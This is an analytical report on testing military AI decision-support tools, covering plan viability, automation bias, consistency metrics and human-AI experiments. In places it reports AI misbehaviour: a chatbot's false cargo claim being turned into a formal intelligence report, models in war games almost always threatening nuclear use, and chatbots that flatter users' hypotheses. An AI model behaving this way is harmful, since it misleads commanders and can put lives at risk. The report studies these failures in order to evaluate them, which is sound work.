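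The fallback needs testing under the same poor conditions. Suppose half the inputs are missing, system B is 60% accurate and a monitor flags 90% of its outputs for analysts to redo. If the analysts are right 90% of the time and B is also 60% accurate on the unflagged outputs, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 87%, just above the requirement. But the analysts are working from the same incomplete feed, and if that lowers their accuracy to 80%, overall accuracy falls to 78% and the unit fails its requirement even though the monitor works. There may also be too few analysts to redo nine outputs in ten, in which case many vehicles will get no label.

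The staff also need a rule for returning to normal use. If they stop using B at 25% loss and resume as soon as the loss falls to 24%, a fluctuating link could make them switch every few minutes. A wider gap avoids this, for example stopping at 25% and resuming only after the loss has stayed below 15% for ten minutes.

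## Evaluating plans and written assessments that have no single right answer

A tester can check a vehicle label against the actual vehicle, but has no known correct answer for a plan of attack or an estimate of an enemy commander's intentions. AI tools now produce such plans and estimates, and some writers think evaluators need a new standard for judging them.

### Pfaff's argument for fit

Pfaff (2026), who directs a research department at the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that reliability is the wrong test for plans and written assessments. Pfaff accepts it for software that classifies objects, describes current conditions or summarises information. An operator can in principle verify a vehicle label, and developers can retrain a model that gets labels wrong. But nobody can verify a plan or a prediction in advance, and people may still disagree about it afterwards,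 because the best available plan may fail and one based on a spurious correlation may succeed.

He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, and more data and computing power often bring a staff closer to it. A mystery, such as what an enemy intends, has no objectively correct solution. For mysteries, Pfaff would judge the whole arrangement of people, models, data and procedures by how well it fits the situation in which it works. He divides fit into three parts:

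- Representational fit is whether the system detects the relevant information and presents it accurately, clearly and without overloading the staff.
- Inferential fit is whether people and software together produce plausible, coherent explanations that suit the context.
- Output and adaptive fit is whether those explanations support timely decisions, and whether feedback leads the staff to revise their picture.

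Commanders and staffs would assess all three in every decision cycle and watch for signs that their understanding was drifting away from events.

Pfaff also cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention to software that is nearly always right. Suppose one system gets 2% of its outputs wrong and its users catch a fifth of those errors, so 1.6% of outputs are wrong and get through. If another system gets 10% wrong but its users catch nine-tenths of the errors, only 1% get through, and the less accurate system is safer. But if those users caught only eight-tenths, 2% would get through and the more accurate system would be safer. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on the share of errors users catch, which has to be measured.

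The main weakness of fit as a standard is that Pfaff's commentary gives no scale or pass mark for any of fit's components, so a staff could claim that its system fits well and an outsider couldn't dispute it. Pfaff compares commanders to predators, which need to catch only enough prey to survive. But a staff can't undo the harm of striking the wrong building, while a predator loses little from a failed chase.

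Parts of his proposal can still be turned into tests. In an exercise, the organisers could destroy a bridge on which the plan depends, then time how long the staff take to notice and change the plan. Repeating this with several staffs, with and without the software, would measure adaptive fit. It would also show how the software affects the staff's response, which testing the model alone could not show.

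### The parts of a plan that an evaluator can check

Most plans raise some questions that have definite answers and some that do not. Suppose a tool proposes that two aircraft strike a radar site at dawn with an infrared-guided weapon and leave before enemy fighters arrive.

| Statement in the plan | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The aircraft have enough fuel | Calculate it from the route and load |
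| The weapon will work in the expected weather | Compare its limits with the forecast |
| The route avoids restricted airspace | Plot it on a current map |
| The radar is at the stated position | Look at recent images |
| Enemy fighters will need 20 minutes to arrive | Score many such forecasts against what happened |
| This is the best available option | Ask experts to judge it |

Only the last statement depends entirely on judgement. A plan that passes the other checks can still be poor, but a plan whose aircraft run out of fuel fails whatever its other merits. The checks therefore set a minimum standard. They limit Pfaff's argument but don't refute it, because two plans that both meet the standard may differ greatly in quality.

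Before the test, the evaluator should write down the constraints that every plan must meet, and then count the plans that break at least one. A short program can check constraints such as fuel or airspace, but a person has to check others, such as whether a plan serves the commander's purpose.

The count should also reflect how serious the violations are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a way to do this for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions. A violation receives a weight of 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if it is medium and 1 if it is high. Their safety score is:

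safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Suppose one planning tool commits a low-severity violation in 16 of 100 plans, and another commits a high-severity violation in 4 of 100. If the severity weights are 0.25 and 1, both tools score 0.96 (1 − 0.16 × 0.25 and 1 − 0.04 × 1). A commander would be unlikely to regard them as equal if the four serious violations were routes over a hospital. Because averages can hide rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate limit. For military plans, it is safer still to report the number of violations at each level of severity.

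The researchers had a language model judge whether each task broke a constraint. This saves labour, but the judging model may miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the plan, so people should recheck a sample of its judgements.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested planning software in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). After the first round, in 2025, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

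DASH-2 followed that summer near Las Vegas, where crews had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes how six teams from industry and one from the Air Force's battle laboratory watched crews at work and designed tools around what they saw. The developers had only two weeks. Crews with the tools then competed against crews without them.

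Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the work, told reporters that the software produced 10 courses of action (proposed plans) in roughly eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. The software was therefore about 400 times as fast per plan. But Claude said its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he said it could propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He described the errors as subtle and said that two weeks was too little time to build in checks.

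In an earlier, more enthusiastic press release, a colonel said DASH-2 had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". The general's account is more useful to an evaluator because it includes a failure, but he didn't say how many of the 10 plans were viable. Without that number, and the same number for the three human plans, nobody can tell whether the software's plans were worse than the crews' or whether it just produced more of them.

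The 400-fold figure also compares software working alone with people, whereas an officer needs to know how long it takes to get a plan they can approve. If an officer needs four minutes to check each plan, checking all 10 takes 40 minutes, far longer than the crew needed to write three. If six are viable and the officer stops at the first viable one, checking takes about six minutes on average, and the software saves time provided that the officer recognises a bad plan.

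Claude expected later versions to make fewer errors. A third round was under way in September 2025, and he said another would follow early in 2026. The DASH-2 results therefore describe tools built in two weeks in 2025, and a buyer should ask for the viability figures from later rounds.

### How many bad plans get past a reviewer

An invented example shows why those figures matter. Software writes 10 plans, 60% of them viable, and a human team writes three, 90% of them viable on average. A reviewer catches 70% of the bad plans and passes all the good ones.

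| | Software | Human team |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans | 6 | 2.7 |
| Bad plans | 4 | 0.3 |
| Bad plans that pass review | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| All plans that pass review | 7.2 | 2.79 |
| Share of passed plans that are bad | 17% | 3% |

The software gives the commander more than twice as many good plans as the human team does, but 17% of its plans are bad, compared with 3% of the human team's. If each plan's quality is independent of the others, the chance that at least one bad plan reaches the commander is 72% for the software and 9% for the human team. The reviewer would have to catch 95% of the software's bad plans to bring its rate down to the human team's.

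The example assumes that the reviewer is as careful with the tenth plan as with the first. If reading 10 plans in a hurry cut the catch rate from 70% to 40%, then 29% of the passed plans would be bad. Subtle errors of the kind Claude described would probably lower the catch rate too.

Automatic checks help. Suppose two of the four bad plans break a written rule, such as the limits of an infrared sensor in cloud, and a program removes them before review. If the reviewer still catches 70% of the remaining bad plans, the share of bad plans among those that pass review falls from 17% to 9%. The improvement could be smaller, because the remaining two may be harder to spot.

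The same error may also affect all the plans at once. If the software ignores the weather, it may do so in all 10 plans, which could leave the commander with no viable plan on a cloudy day. Evaluators should therefore measure how often a set contains no viable plan, as well as the average share of plans that are viable.

### Blind ratings and agreement between raters

Beyond the minimum standard, evaluators have to rely on experienced officers to rate the plans. The officers should not know whether a person or a machine wrote each plan, since they may favour one or the other. Removing the author's name isn't enough if the software writes longer plans or always uses the same headings, so evaluators should first put all the plans into one format. The officers should also rate any plan that a unit has carried out before they learn its outcome. Otherwise they may mark down a sensible plan that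 failed through bad luck, which is the problem Pfaff raises.

At least two officers should rate each plan independently. Suppose two of them judge 50 plans. Both call 30 viable, both call 10 unviable, and they disagree on the other 10, with each officer calling five of those viable. They agree on 80% of the plans. But each officer calls 70% of the plans viable, so they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is then:

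κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Here kappa compares the officers' verdicts with each other, not with a correct answer. A value of 0.52 indicates considerable disagreement, and the evaluator should find out why. Perhaps one officer took "viable" to mean possible and the other took it to mean sensible, which clearer instructions would fix. If they understood the word in the same way but differed over how much risk to accept, the disagreement is real, and the report should show it rather than hide it by averaging their scores.

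Agreement between raters doesn't prove that a plan is good. Two officers trained at the same school may prefer the same familiar plan and reject an unusual one that would have worked. Including a few plans with known faults shows whether the raters can detect those faults.

The evaluator must also decide which plans to compare. Software that writes 10 plans is more likely to produce an excellent one, and a terrible one, than a source that writes fewer. Raters could score a random plan from each source, and then the plan that a staff chose from each set. The second comparison is closer to real use because it reflects how well the staff chooses.

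### Checking a written assessment claim by claim

An intelligence assessment may have no single correct wording, but most of its sentences make claims that can be checked. The evaluator splits the assessment into separate claims, looks for each one in the sources that the writer or the software used, and records whether the sources support it, contradict it or do not mention it. Source support is the share of claims that the sources support.

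Even when a high percentage of claims are supported, many assessments can contain at least one unsupported claim. If an assessment makes 12 independent claims and each has a 97% chance of being supported, the chance that all 12 are supported is only 69% (0.97¹²). An error about a ship's length is harmless if the recommendation doesn't depend on it, so the evaluator should mark the claims the recommendation does depend on and report separately how many of them are supported.

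Changes in certainty count as errors too. If a source states that a lorry "may" carry missiles and the assessment drops the word "may", the source no longer supports the claim. When an assessment draws a conclusion from several sources, the evaluator has to check the inference as well as the individual facts. One report might place a ship in a port and another might place a weapons factory near that port, but neither supports the claim that the ship carries weapons.

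Source support measures whether an assessment is faithful to its sources, but those sources can be wrong. An assessment that repeated the outdated database entry for the school at Minab would have been fully supported. Evaluators therefore also need the date-stamped reference truth.

A summary can also mislead by leaving facts out. Before the test, two analysts can list the facts that a commander would need from a set of reports. If the summary contains six of the eight facts on their list, it has omitted a quarter of them. A summary that copied every report in full would omit nothing, so the evaluator should also record each summary's length. The list should always include evidence against the main conclusion, because without it a commander can't tell that the conclusion is in doubt.

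### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an assessment with this kind of unsupported claim. The assessment circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, and stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

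Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* retells CNN's account of how the error arose. An analyst in the special operations forces asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's cargo manifest. The reporting came from Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

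Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the operation, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called the operation off. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the ship continued its voyage.

The whole account relies on sources CNN did not name, and some parts have more support than others. A Lithuanian retelling, tv3.lt's *CNN*, preserves the number of sources behind most of the claims.

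| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| US forces planned to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two unnamed sources |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | One of those two and another unnamed person |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One unnamed source |
| Similar cases have occurred in US intelligence | One unnamed source |

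CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. Homeland Security Newswire's statement that the supposed components were bound for Iran therefore goes beyond CNN's account. CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*.

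These gaps make it impossible to identify the kind of error. The Maritime Executive says that the chatbot "made up a conclusion" and calls this a hallucination. That may be right, or the chatbot may have misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest or linked a true report about one cargo to the wrong ship.

Hindustan Times reported that neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific had issued an official statement. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three Democratic senators later asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate both this case and the Minab strike. Their letter referred to "potential AI-hallucination", but Gulf News notes that the material they released did not independently establish the failures. Outsiders also can't tell from one source's remark how often similar errors occur, because that would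 require systematic incident reporting.

If CNN's account is right, the case bears on Pfaff's argument in two ways. Whether to board a Chinese ship in wartime is a mystery in his sense, but what the ship carried was a puzzle. Somebody could have traced the words "nuclear weapons components" back to a line in the manifest or an intercept before any aircraft took off. Testing the chatbot alone would also have missed part of the problem, because the second use of AI made a doubtful answer look like an ordinary intelligence report, so commanders had no reason to suspect where it came from. The people around the software caught the error, but very late.

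An evaluator could test the same sequence with manifests of known, harmless cargo. Analysts would question the chatbot and write their reports in the usual way, and the evaluator would count how many false claims remained after each step. The evaluator should also record whether the finished report identifies which statements came from a chatbot. Hindustan Times cites intelligence experts who told CNN that the US government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce.

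### Consistency over repeated runs and rewordings

A language model may give different answers to the same question, but an officer usually sees only one. The evaluator therefore repeats each question many times to measure how much the answers vary.

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency for tasks that an agent either completes or fails. If p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is:

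consistency = (2p − 1)²

The final score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent completes it in every run, 0.64 if in nine runs out of ten, and 0 if in half of them. A task that the agent fails every time also scores 1, because it fails consistently, so the score needs to be reported with an accuracy figure.

With few runs, the formula makes agents look more consistent than they are. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task and the tester runs it five times, it will usually succeed two or three times, but sometimes it will succeed or fail all five times by chance. Across many such tests, its score averages 0.2, although its true consistency is 0. With 20 runs per test, the average falls to 0.05.

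An evaluator can measure how often two runs of a tool give the same recommendation. Suppose a tool answers the same question about a crisis 20 times and recommends a blockade 12 times, talks five times and a strike three times. The 20 runs form 190 pairs, and the advice matches in 79 of them (66 for the blockade, 10 for talks and 3 for the strike), so the agreement is 42%. Raters should first sort the answers by the action they recommend, since two replies may use different words for the same advice.

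The evaluator then rewords the question without changing its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues divide the accuracy on reworded tasks by the original accuracy and cap the result at 1. This ratio can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks with either wording, but the new wording makes it fail 15 it used to complete and complete 15 it used to fail. The ratio is 1, although the outcome changed in 30 tasks. Counting the changed outcomes would reveal this. Similar tests change the format of the data, such as how dates are written, or make a database time out to see whether the agent recovers.

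A commander who asks for several courses of action wants them to differ, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may want varied methods in open-ended creative work. But all the plans should give the same number of enemy vehicles at a given bridge and the same range for a given aircraft. Evaluators should therefore measure the consistency of facts and constraints separately from the consistency of ideas.

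### Agent reliability compared with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues define twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The predictability measures, which include calibration and the Brier score, use the model's stated confidence. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found only small improvements in reliability over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose noticeably faster. Models from the leading developers had similar scores, so a buyer couldn't solve the problem by changing supplier.

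The researchers' predictability score depends partly on accuracy, although they describe their measures as independent of it. The score is 1 minus the Brier score. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence scores 0.79, while one that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% scores 0.95. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the gap comes entirely from accuracy. Their main finding still holds. If anything, the small overall improvement is more striking, because the rise in accuracy should have lifted the predictability score.

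The study covered natural variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, so a military evaluator would have to test deception separately. Its result is a good reason not to accept a new model's higher accuracy as proof that the model is more dependable, but it can't be used to estimate how reliable a particular planning tool is.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers also place language models in war games, where there is rarely a single right move. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) reports that chatbots in a preprint from King's College London almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons.

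A chatbot that makes the same threat in nearly every game is highly consistent, but the threat may still be a bad choice, which is a different problem from erratic advice. The evaluator has to measure both how much the choices vary and whether they are acceptable.

To judge whether the model's choices are acceptable, the evaluator needs to know how experienced people behave in the same game. The scenario may leave every player with few alternatives, and threatening to use nuclear weapons is much less serious than launching them. If officers made such threats in one game in ten and the model did so in nine in ten, that would be strong evidence that its advice differs from theirs. If both made threats in nine games in ten, the high rate would probably be due more to the scenario than to the model.

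A chatbot that plays a national leader in a wargame makes each move itself, whereas a decision-support system gives advice that a staff may reject. A test closer to real use would give some officers the model's advice during the game and compare their moves with those of officers who played without it.

A tester can combine the war game with the consistency measures by stopping the game at one decision and running that decision many times. The tester then changes details that should not affect the advice, such as the names of the countries or the order of the options, and afterwards one that should, such as whether the enemy has withdrawn its forces. The advice is unstable if it changes with the order of the options. If it stays the same after the enemy withdraws, it is consistent but fails to take the withdrawal into account.

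### Tools that confirm what the user already thinks

A question can also lead a tool towards the answer the user expects. Princeton researchers found that talking to a popular chatbot in its default form affected people much as confirmatory evidence did, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) cites their work as a warning for military users.

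The risk is greatest when an analyst asks only for evidence that supports a hypothesis, because a tool can find something in a large store of reports to support almost any suspicion. Many ordinary industrial goods, such as pumps and valves, also have nuclear uses, so a tool asked whether a cargo could belong to a nuclear programme may correctly answer "yes" even when the cargo is harmless.

To see how little such an answer may be worth, suppose a tool finds supporting evidence for 90% of true hypotheses and 80% of false ones. An analyst who thinks a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true asks the tool, which finds support. The new probability is:

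(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 33%

The answer should raise the analyst's confidence by only three points, but a page of supporting quotations could raise it far more. Every quotation might be accurate, so a test that checks only whether the sources support the answer would not detect this problem.

The evaluator can test for this by asking about each case in three ways: neutrally, with a hint that the cargo is military, and with a hint that it is civilian. Suppose that in 50 cases the tool answers "military" 20 times to the neutral question, 35 times with the military hint and 10 times with the civilian hint. Switching from one hint to the other therefore changed the answer in at least 25 of the 50 cases. If the evaluator knows the true cargo, they can also count how often a hint turned a right answer into a wrong one.

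A unit can also reduce the risk by requiring analysts to give the tool at least two competing explanations and ask what evidence would distinguish them. The tool may still favour whichever explanation comes first, so the evaluator should repeat the test with the order reversed.

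## Measuring how people and systems perform together

Testing the software alone can't show how often a unit will reach a wrong answer, because an officer may correct the software's mistakes or overrule it when it is right. The evaluator has to test people and software together, then compare the result with what each achieves alone.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording what people do with each output. The two can differ, since an officer who distrusts the software but has no time to check its outputs may still accept nearly all of them.

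Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, measured both participants' stated attitudes and their behaviour in a simulated space mission. Participants who reported more faith in technology were no more likely to agree with the software. Giving participants more information about the situation changed how often they followed bad advice, but did not significantly change how capable they rated the software. An evaluator using only the questionnaires would have missed the change in behaviour.

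*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger survey experiment that did find a link between trust and reliance. People with the least trust in AI changed their answers less often on its advice. Trust scores may therefore help to explain reliance, but evaluators still need to record reliance directly.

### Acceptance rates and joint accuracy

In an invented example, operators receive 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right.

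| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operators accept | 88 | 7 |
| Operators reject | 2 | 3 |

The operators accept 95% of the recommendations. That sounds reasonable for a system that is right 90% of the time, but it hides the fact that they caught only three of the ten errors. The evaluator should report these rates separately:

- Right outputs accepted: 88 / 90 = 98%
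- Wrong outputs rejected: 3 / 10 = 30%

Rejecting the two correct outputs was undue rejection, which some researchers call algorithm aversion. The seven accepted errors may be cases of automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. But accepting a wrong output isn't always over-reliance. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little evidence against the software's classification and about a minute to look for more. The evaluator should therefore record what other evidence the operator could have used.

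Joint accuracy is the share of final answers that are right. If each recommendation answers a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong one produces the right answer, so joint accuracy here is (88 + 3) / 100 = 91%. With more than two possible answers, an operator can reject a wrong recommendation and choose another wrong answer. If that happened in one of the three rejections, joint accuracy would be 90%.

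The operators' 91% accuracy with the software means little unless we know how accurate each is alone. The software alone was right 90% of the time, so the operators added one point. If similar operators scored 85% on the same cases without the software, it raised accuracy by six points. Those operators should be a separate group, because people who see a case twice may remember it, and they should have the same time limit.

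Ten errors are also too few for a firm conclusion. If operators catch three of the ten, the true share of errors they catch could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Measuring that share well requires a test with far more wrong outputs than a good system produces in an ordinary week.

### When the pair can do better than either alone

Suppose a task has two possible answers. Let h be the accuracy of the person alone, a the accuracy of the system alone, and f the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. If the person is equally likely to give way whether the system is right or wrong, then:

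joint accuracy = h + f × (a − h)

The formula holds because the share of cases in which only the system is right, minus the share in which only the person is right, equals the system's accuracy minus the person's. An analyst who is right 80% of the time and defers to a 90% accurate system in half of their disagreements will reach 85%. Under this formula, joint accuracy always lies between the two separate accuracies, so the pair can't be more accurate than the better of the two.

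To do that, the analyst must switch to the system's answer more often when the system is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the analyst and the system each judge the same 1,000 vehicles and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 260 vehicles, and the system is right on 180 of these. If the analyst switches on 162 of the 180 and on only 24 of the other 80, the number of correct answers rises from the analyst's original 800 to 800 + 162 − 24 = 938, or 93.8%.

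Experimental evidence in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* suggests that when an aid is more reliable than its user, the person generally performs better with it than alone, but not as well as they would by relying on it completely.

*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* compared the performance of people using an automated aid with models of how well two judges could combine their information. The aid gave a yes-or-no judgement and its level of certainty. Its sensitivity, a measure of how well it separated targets from everything else, was 3. It would therefore be right about 93% of the time if half the cases were targets and it favoured neither answer. Even so, the people using it performed close to the least efficient models and combined information less efficiently than pairs of people did. The researchers concluded that participants strongly underused the aid.

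Wrongly rejecting a system's output can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

### The nine-country aircraft experiment

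Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds of 7 or 10 seconds each, with some of the aircraft's features hidden.

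In most rounds, participants gave an answer, saw advice, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers told participants that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. They randomised whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected the response to AI advice to depend on what people knew about AI, because a little knowledge can make people overconfident. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top.

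The curve fits their theory, but it is weak evidence about automation bias. It counts changes towards both right and wrong advice, so the drop to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people rejected more good advice. Few people scored near the top of the index, which ran from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.23. The statistical models also explained only about 2% of the variation in whether people changed their answers.

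A separate analysis is more informative because it distinguishes helpful changes from harmful ones. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes were improvements for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with a lot.

Participants averaged 2.65 correct out of five practice rounds (53%), hardly better than a coin toss. Horowitz and Kahn argued that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently from the public, but their later work with cadets gives reason to doubt this.

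### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

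| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Practice rounds right | 77% | 52% |
| AI background index (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Predicted chance of following wrong AI advice in easier rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, and the uncertainty ranges (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public) don't overlap. The researchers used only the easier rounds for this comparison because participants could check the aircraft against a guide in those rounds. In the harder rounds, one identifying feature was completely hidden.

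The cadets also changed their answers less often overall than the public did. The paper reports the rates as 6.5% against 11.6% in the text but 14% against 23% in the tables, and does not explain the difference. In both sets, the cadets' rate is roughly 60% of the public's.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to them. The young members of the public responded to neither description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' confidence was better justified. In this experiment, however, the supposedly well-tested adviser was right no more often than the other one, so following it more did not make the cadets more accurate, even though paying attention to test evidence is a good habit.

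The published figures on undue rejection are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that cadets were as averse to algorithms as the public. They say the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but their totals are too large for that. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and AI advice should have appeared in four-ninths of them, or about 524. The analysis includes 516 cadet rounds, nearly all of the expected 524.

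About half of those 516 rounds, or 258, should have contained correct advice. The researchers count 229 rejections among them. But if the cadets' first answers were about as accurate as they had been in practice, about 199 of the 258 already agreed with the advice. So most of the "rejections" were probably cadets keeping an answer that the AI had just confirmed. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how often either group rejected good advice that they needed.

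The same calculation makes the cadets' resistance to bad advice look stronger. Wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right. If first answers were again as accurate as in practice, cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 10% of the rounds where they were right at first and the advice was wrong, and the public did so in about 35%.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. In their model, neither AI background nor trust predicted who followed wrong advice. Cadets may have been more motivated, or West Point may select people who are good at such tasks. The public also took the survey three years earlier, before chatbots had made AI mistakes familiar. The researchers argue that this gap matters little, but surveying a new public sample would be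 a better way to check.

The advice was right only about half the time, which limits the experiment further. By the formula above, anyone who does better than guessing loses accuracy by always following such advice. A cadet who ignored every recommendation would have done well, so the results can't show whether cadets would make good use of a reliable system. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. If the software has already marked a vehicle on the screen, an officer may never form an independent view and could be easier to mislead.

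Cadets aren't experienced targeters either, and a wrong answer in a 12-minute survey has no consequences. The experiment is still good evidence that groups can differ greatly in how they respond to bad advice. An evaluator should therefore test the people who will use the system, since a result from students or the public may not apply to them.

### An aid that failed in particular weather

In the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars who had to decide whether to land a probe. They examined charts of the proposed path, made an initial decision, saw the recommendation of an "AI Mission Computer", and then made a final decision. Ninety people worked with a computer that was always right. Another 90 had one that was right 60% of the time and failed in specific weather conditions, which nobody told them about.

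A third of each group saw only the charts. The others first saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry, and half of them also had to answer questions about it. Everyone who saw this information then judged whether conditions were safe enough for a landing. The computer also gave them its own assessment of the conditions, which was correct even in the unreliable version. All participants completed ten landings.

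When people who saw this background information used the unreliable computer, their agreement with wrong advice fell towards 40% and their agreement with right advice rose towards 100%. Taken at face value, these figures give a joint accuracy of about 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 60% = 84%, compared with 60% for the computer alone.

But the computer's landing recommendations may have contributed little to that 84%. In the group with the perfect computer, people with the background information made the right landing decision in 80% to 95% of cases before they saw its recommendation, although by then they knew the computer's assessment of the conditions. Someone who already knows that a dust storm covers the landing site may not need a recommendation to abort.

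The researchers conclude that the extra information helped people tell when the computer failed, but their results don't show that users learned to do this. People could have rejected bad advice because their own assessment was better, without noticing any connection between the weather and the computer's mistakes. Each person saw only about four errors. To test for learning, an evaluator could check whether users reject more wrong outputs in later rounds than in earlier ones, and ask them before each output whether they expect it to be right.

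The errors were also easier to catch than many military ones, because the researchers designed them for novices to detect. Even then, people with the most information followed about two in five wrong recommendations. They also reported that the task took more effort.

### Whether a poor aid is worse than none

Srivastava and colleagues chose 60% because it is below 70%, which they call the standard threshold and take from a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. Researchers often cite 70% as the point below which people would do better without an aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* puts the threshold at around 75% and adds that people may keep relying on a poor aid when they would do better to ignore it.

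The figure can't be a general rule. The formula for joint accuracy implies that following an aid indiscriminately helps whenever the aid is more accurate than the person. A system that is right 70% of the time would help a novice who is right 55% of the time and harm an analyst who is right 90% of the time. A person who knew when the aid was likely to be right could benefit from it even if its overall accuracy was low.

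The kind of error an aid makes matters as well as how often it errs. Suppose a district has 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military. One aid flags all 50 and also 300 civilian vehicles, while another misses all 50 and flags 250 civilian vehicles. Both are right 70% of the time. An analyst using the first aid can safely skip the 650 vehicles it did not flag, but the second aid does not help the analyst find any of the military ones. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) therefore treated reliability and the alarm threshold as separate questions in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, a drone-simulator study in which software and operators searched for military targets at the same time.

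An aid can also affect the user's other work. If an operator is monitoring a radio while watching video, a mediocre detector might free enough attention to improve the radio work, or raise so many false alarms that both tasks suffer. Evaluators should therefore measure performance on every task the operator has to do. A buyer can treat 70% as a reason to test an aid carefully against the unit's human baseline, but not as a pass mark.

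### Misplaced blame when results come late

Users can sensibly adjust how much they rely on a tool only if they know which of its outputs were wrong. In a military operation, they may learn the result hours or weeks later, after making many decisions based on several tools. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with a naval command game.

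Each player had five aircraft to defend an aircraft carrier and attack an enemy one. Every minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players had 30 seconds to decide. They saw the final score at the end of each game. The researchers analysed six games from each of 26 players.

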